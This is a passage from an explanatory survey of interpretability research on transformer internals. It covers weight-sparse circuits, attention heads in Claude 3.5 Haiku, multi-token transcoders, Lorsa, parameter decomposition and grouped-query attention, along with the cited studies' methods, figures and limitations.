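These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to explain the largest models directly. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used the maps to apply that change to the ordinary one, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation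 mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' actual computations. The isolated indirect-object circuit had a similar problem. Sparse weights make a circuit easier to read, but researchers still need to test whether it matches what the model computes.

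### From one task to a whole layer

A circuit for agreement explains one choice on one kind of sentence, but an account of an MLP layer would have to explain what its neurons do on all text. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many positions. Those neurons are irrelevant to the difference between Dallas and Oakland, but a full account of their layers would have to include them.

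We also can't just collect circuits until they cover the layer, because the same neuron may do different things in different circuits. The readability results suggest that this is common when the neuron's activation is weak.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much one can explain without choosing a task first. They zeroed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when each weight mattered, such as after a verb of speech.

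To check a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and switching the weight on everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would undo all the damage without explaining anything.

In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed on text the language model hadn't seen, as did 9.6% in another sparse model trained on simple stories. Only 1.5% passed in an ordinary model trained on the same stories, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Such a rule specifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and even by this limited standard, about 85% of the nonzero weights remain unexplained in the best case.

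## What stays hard to read in attention

Researchers now have usable small units for an MLP layer, either its own neurons or a transcoder's features. In an attention layer, the obvious candidates are the heads, since there are few of them and we can calculate exactly what each one moves once its pattern is fixed. But we can't tell from the formula what a head is for, or whether it has only one purpose. This is why Luger and colleagues reverse the contrast drawn in 2021 and say that attention layers are the ones that lack a good decomposition.

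Most studies of attention heads start from a single task, as the indirect-object study did, but Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, starts from the head. It collects the passages in a broad dataset where the head attends most strongly, plots the head's queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions, and splits its attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did. Luger and colleagues used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with very uneven success.

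### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-explained head performs induction on sounds. In one poem, a line ends in "dream" and a later line in "gleam". At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break that followed "dream". The attention score comes mainly from pairing a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break as in ordinary induction, reading a line-break feature and writing one that promotes a line break. The approximate matching therefore happens entirely in the QK circuit. Other induction heads match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists. Heads in early layers more often match the exact token.

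An early-layer head already known to help compute line width turned out to have three unrelated behaviours. Its known behaviour is to attend from a line break to the previous one. It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1, because the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs each form separate clusters for the three behaviours, with few examples outside them. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown.

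Kamath and colleagues studied the answer-selection head in a multiple-choice case, but none of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The head was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue. In each case, the QK circuit matched a feature indicating that the model was about to produce some content with a feature marking that content as relevant, and the OV circuit copied that content.

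The answer-selection head could have many behaviours that look alike, or a single general one. Plots of its queries, keys and outputs didn't settle this, because each formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues then multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that produced similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts, and their directions in the residual stream were nearly at right angles to each other. The head's key weights therefore map many distinct features to almost the same key. For the year behaviour of the line-width head, by contrast, the closest features were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new text.

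The fourth head is only partly understood. It often attends from one place name to another, and seems to avoid places that belong together. This was tested on 185 generated sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.17). The query and key weights reverse this to −0.47, while the similarity to foreign cities is close to zero.

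On ordinary text, the rule is much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the fourth head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a", so the fourth head was again linking two things that didn't match. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so the mismatch between countries can't fully explain the original 0.87. Many of the head's other examples don't clearly fit the rule, and some have nothing to do with places.

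### Several jobs in one head

The line-width head is polysemantic, but its three behaviours need not interfere with each other as a neuron's do, because a head's output can point in many directions. Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when it attends within a year and (0, 1) when it attends within a long word. A later layer that reads with (1, 0) receives only the information about years, without needing another head to separate the two. A neuron, by contrast, always writes along the same direction. If it writes (1, 1) for both cats and cars, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

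Luger and colleagues count this reliance on other neurons as superposition, and conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition but a neuron can't. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires more features than dimensions, so under it two neurons could share two features without superposition. Neurons still differ from heads, though, because you can never tell from a polysemantic neuron's output alone which of its features was active.

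It isn't clear whether the line-width head also takes part in superposition. Luger and colleagues propose testing this by finding weights for three heads that each perform one of the behaviours, then checking whether their outputs add up to the original head's output. They have not yet done this, and a general method would have to do it for heads whose behaviours are much harder to separate.

### Why rank gets in the way

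Transcoders suit MLP layers partly because a transcoder feature has the same form as a neuron, reading along one direction and writing along another. The closest equivalent for attention would be a large set of heads of size 1, whose QK and OV circuits both have rank 1. Luger and colleagues suspect that such heads can't reproduce every real head.

To see one reason attention stays hard to read, suppose a head looks for an item that matches the query in both colour and type. Each match adds 1 to the score and each mismatch subtracts 1. There are four items, one for each combination of colour and type. We can compare this head with a pair of rank-1 heads, one that checks colour and one that checks type.

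| Item | Score | Weight in one head | Average weight in two rank-1 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Only colour matches | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Only type matches | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Neither matches | −2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Even with larger scores, each head in the pair would divide its attention equally between the two items that match on its property, so the average weight on the correct item could never exceed 0.5. The original head does better because it adds the two comparisons before the softmax.

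One problem with adding rank-1 comparisons before the softmax is how many are needed. An induction head that works for any token has to match each token with its own "previous token" feature, and every independent match takes up another dimension. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from terms that each pair one query feature with one key feature. They couldn't closely approximate the original patterns with far fewer active terms than a head has dimensions. About 1,000 features, all for some form of induction, contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't reduce the error. Individual features were often readable. For example, one handled induction on surnames, and another on syllables in words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the rank-1 design rather than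 the training.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found a similar limit with a different method. They trained a replacement for the attention layers of Pythia-160M, and it became much less accurate when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. Two groups have failed to reduce QK circuits to a few simple pieces, but neither has shown that it can't be done.

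A high-rank head can still be easy to describe. For example, "attend to whatever followed the last copy of this token" is a short rule that covers the entire vocabulary. Nobody has found such a rule for the answer-selection head. Luger and colleagues hope that most attention behaviours need only two to six dimensions, since researchers have interpreted features of about that size before.

### Letting a feature use several heads

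Jermyn and colleagues made more progress on what heads move than on why they attend where they do. They present the work as preliminary, like results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Their multi-token transcoder computes features at each source position, moves them using the original model's attention patterns, and decodes them at the destination. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the heads' patterns. If a feature has activation z_s at position s and coefficient c_h for head h, its activation at position t is

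Σ_s (Σ_h c_h A^h_ts) z_s.

Suppose a feature for plural subjects has an activation of 3 at "keys", and two heads attend from "door" to "keys" with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If both coefficients are 0.5, the mixed weight is 0.4, and the feature arrives at "door" with an activation of 1.2.

Many of the 100,000 features trained on an 18-layer model had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform it. Other features attended to the current token and, with a negative coefficient, to the previous one. A single head can't do this, because attention weights are never negative.

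Jermyn and colleagues also used these transcoders to ask whether the conditions under which a head attends are related to the information it moves. The QK and OV circuits have separate weights, so training could in principle pair any condition with any content. If the two were unrelated, features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained without information about attention, should describe the moved content just as well.

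They compared the transcoder's features with autoencoder features, each paired with the head that moved it most in the given context. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, which is weak evidence for a connection. They also trained a transcoder that allowed one head per feature but had to use features learned by an autoencoder. Its features were substantially harder to interpret than those of transcoders that learned their own, and it reproduced the layer about as well or worse, except when very few features were active and the error was high.

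The two conditions are therefore probably coupled, so studying the OV circuit alone, with the attention pattern frozen, may group together things that the model moves under different conditions.

### Thousands of smaller heads

A multi-token transcoder borrows the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain them. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, the substitute that He and colleagues trained, learns its own. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of heads that each read one direction at the source and write one direction at the destination. A Lorsa head's activation at position t is

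z_t = Σ_s A_ts (w_v · x_s),

where w_v is the direction it reads, and the head adds z_t times its output direction to the stream. Only the heads with the largest activations at a position contribute there. Like an ordinary head's output, z_t splits exactly by source.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
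| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

The queries and keys have to stay at full size, so giving each small head its own would take too many weights. Instead, each group of 64 or 128 heads shares one QK circuit. A group therefore closely resembles an ordinary head in which only a few value dimensions are active at once.

Lorsa recovers several known kinds of head in a narrower form. In Pythia-160M, He et al. found separate induction heads for "you", for surnames and for Italian text, as well as heads that continue a number sequence and heads that attend to the start of the text by default. In Llama, six heads fetch the numbers in "36+62=", three for each number. For 36, one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another group of heads attends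 to words about one topic, such as the presidency, from every later position in the sentence.

An automatic test measured how well a language model could describe Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features. The heads scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. In the 2026 conference version, He and colleagues also describe induction heads that match characters inside tokens, and report clear circuits in a toy transformer in which every part had been replaced with a sparse substitute.

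However, the split into narrow heads may go too far. Luger and colleagues point out that if each unit can write only one direction, a behaviour such as copying, which moves many kinds of information, has to appear as many separate units. The induction heads for "you" and for surnames could be parts of a single behaviour. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar mixtures of heads, they found groups of all sizes, with no gap between narrow and broad behaviours, so the clustering gives no natural cutoff.

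It is also uncertain how closely Lorsa's attention follows the model's. When He and colleagues kept the original QK weights fixed, Lorsa left 12.4% of the output variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned its own. They conclude that the learned QK weights capture something the original ones do not. But a substitute that attends differently from the model could also produce the right output by a different route, a problem Olah demonstrated for transcoders. Most Lorsa heads were never active, and early attempts to find one Lorsa head feeding the queries or keys of another failed. That is a serious gap, because induction in the original models works through this kind of composition.

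OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with MLP transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the resulting attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which have separate nodes for transcoder features and Lorsa heads. Selecting a Lorsa node shows which query and key features, alone and in pairs, contributed most to its attention. Earlier graphs took attention as given, whereas these can explain it, but only as computed by Lorsa, the substitute for the model's own attention.

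### One job in several heads

Lorsa and multi-token transcoders are both meant to undo attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads that also do other things. Researchers have built a toy model in which two heads perform five behaviours, so such superposition is possible, but it is less clear how common it is in trained language models.

Jermyn and colleagues tested this by restricting each feature of their transcoder to one head. For the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition. The results also fit an explanation that assumes less, which is that a feature able to mix patterns from several heads is more flexible. For example, it can subtract one head's pattern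 from another's, which would improve its performance even if every head had one interpretable function.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. An autoencoder trained on the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there. Heads in both layers may therefore have been moving the same information, which would reduce the number of features needed even if no single behaviour depended on both layers.

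He et al. traced each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M back to the original heads and counted how many it took to supply 90% of its output. The main text reports that about 25% of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. In the appendix, about half come mainly from one head, a quarter from two and a quarter from three or more. The 25% may count only the last group. A Lorsa head can also be spread over several original heads without superposition. The Lorsa head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are known induction heads, so they may just be performing one function together.

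Another approach splits the weights without assuming that heads are the right units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. They train the pieces so that only a few matter on any given text. Removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, should leave the output almost unchanged. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had used an earlier version of the approach to recover the parts of a toy induction circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

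One approach treats the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix and the key weights as another, then splits each matrix into pieces, so a single piece can belong to several heads. Each attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of one query piece and one key piece. In one layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, and most had substantial weights in every head. Some had clear roles. For example, one key piece responded to "it" and one query piece responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and together they detected phrases like "it is".

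One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others attend there less strongly. Removing a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other query piece had no clear effect. This is good evidence that one part of the weights controls the behaviour in several heads. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because that piece is the largest in the query matrix and matters on 97% of tokens. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the previous token, which may be why the model uses several. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the evidence for that as weak.

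They also distinguish distributed behaviour from superposed behaviour, which requires a layer to perform more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. Their experiment shows distributed behaviour. Luger and colleagues set a similar standard. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but makes sense when several heads are viewed together, and they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The previous-token behaviour doesn't qualify, because it is plainly visible in one head. There is good evidence that heads share work, but the idea that they store many behaviours in superposition, as MLP neurons do, is still a plausible guess.

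### Fewer directions and fewer heads

If whole heads are too coarse, one can also study the directions inside each head without training new units. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applied singular value decomposition to the weights of GPT-2 small and learned which of the resulting rank-1 pieces each task needs. The indirect-object task needed about 9% of them, and suppressing the rest lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70. On the task of continuing a date range with a later year, keeping 5% of the pieces gave an exact-match score of only 0.33, so that reduction lost much of what the model does.

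Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, part of the indirect-object circuit. Its strongest piece responds to the first token of a text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later ones. Another is positive on names and negative on action words such as "went" and "gave", and a third responds to names, often more at their first mention. The researchers interpret the three pieces as independent computations in one head. The first piece looks separate, but the other two both concern names and could be parts of one computation. The prompts also came from a narrow task, which can hide most of what a head does, as the line-width head shows.

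Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pieces at right angles, with no more pieces than the matrix's rank, so it can't fully separate superposed features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tests this in toy heads with up to twice as many features as dimensions. Most singular directions still matched a single feature. The extra features mainly shared the weakest direction, where they could be mistaken for one another. If real heads resemble these toy ones, their strongest pieces may therefore be fairly trustworthy.

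Changing the model can also leave fewer heads to explain. Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections, then computed attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. To account for 90% of the attention contributions in ten graphs, they needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. In one example, five heads were enough to reach a threshold of 80%, while the original model needed more than forty.

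*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that grouped-query attention, a common design, has a similar effect. In this design, several heads share the same key and value weights, which saves memory. Venkatesh compared Qwen2.5 models, which use this design, with Pythia models, which give each head its own weights. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage.

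| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2–5 | 1 |
| Induction on random tokens | 22–28 | 2–6 |
| Recalling facts known to every model in the family | 50–135 | 1 |

The induction row leaves out the smallest Pythia model, which couldn't do the task. For facts, the text reports that the smallest Qwen model needed eight removals, but the results table lists one.

The comparison can't show that grouped-query attention causes the difference. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts also had a different format for each family. The counts aren't directly comparable either, because Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of key and value weights, so removing one set of values disables six query heads at once.

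In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing it might damage almost everything the model does afterwards, in which case the result would be weak evidence of a circuit for names or facts. The control experiments don't rule this out, because they removed heads in other layers. Even if the design does concentrate a task in one head, someone still has to explain that head, which may have several unrelated jobs or a high-rank one that nobody can yet describe.
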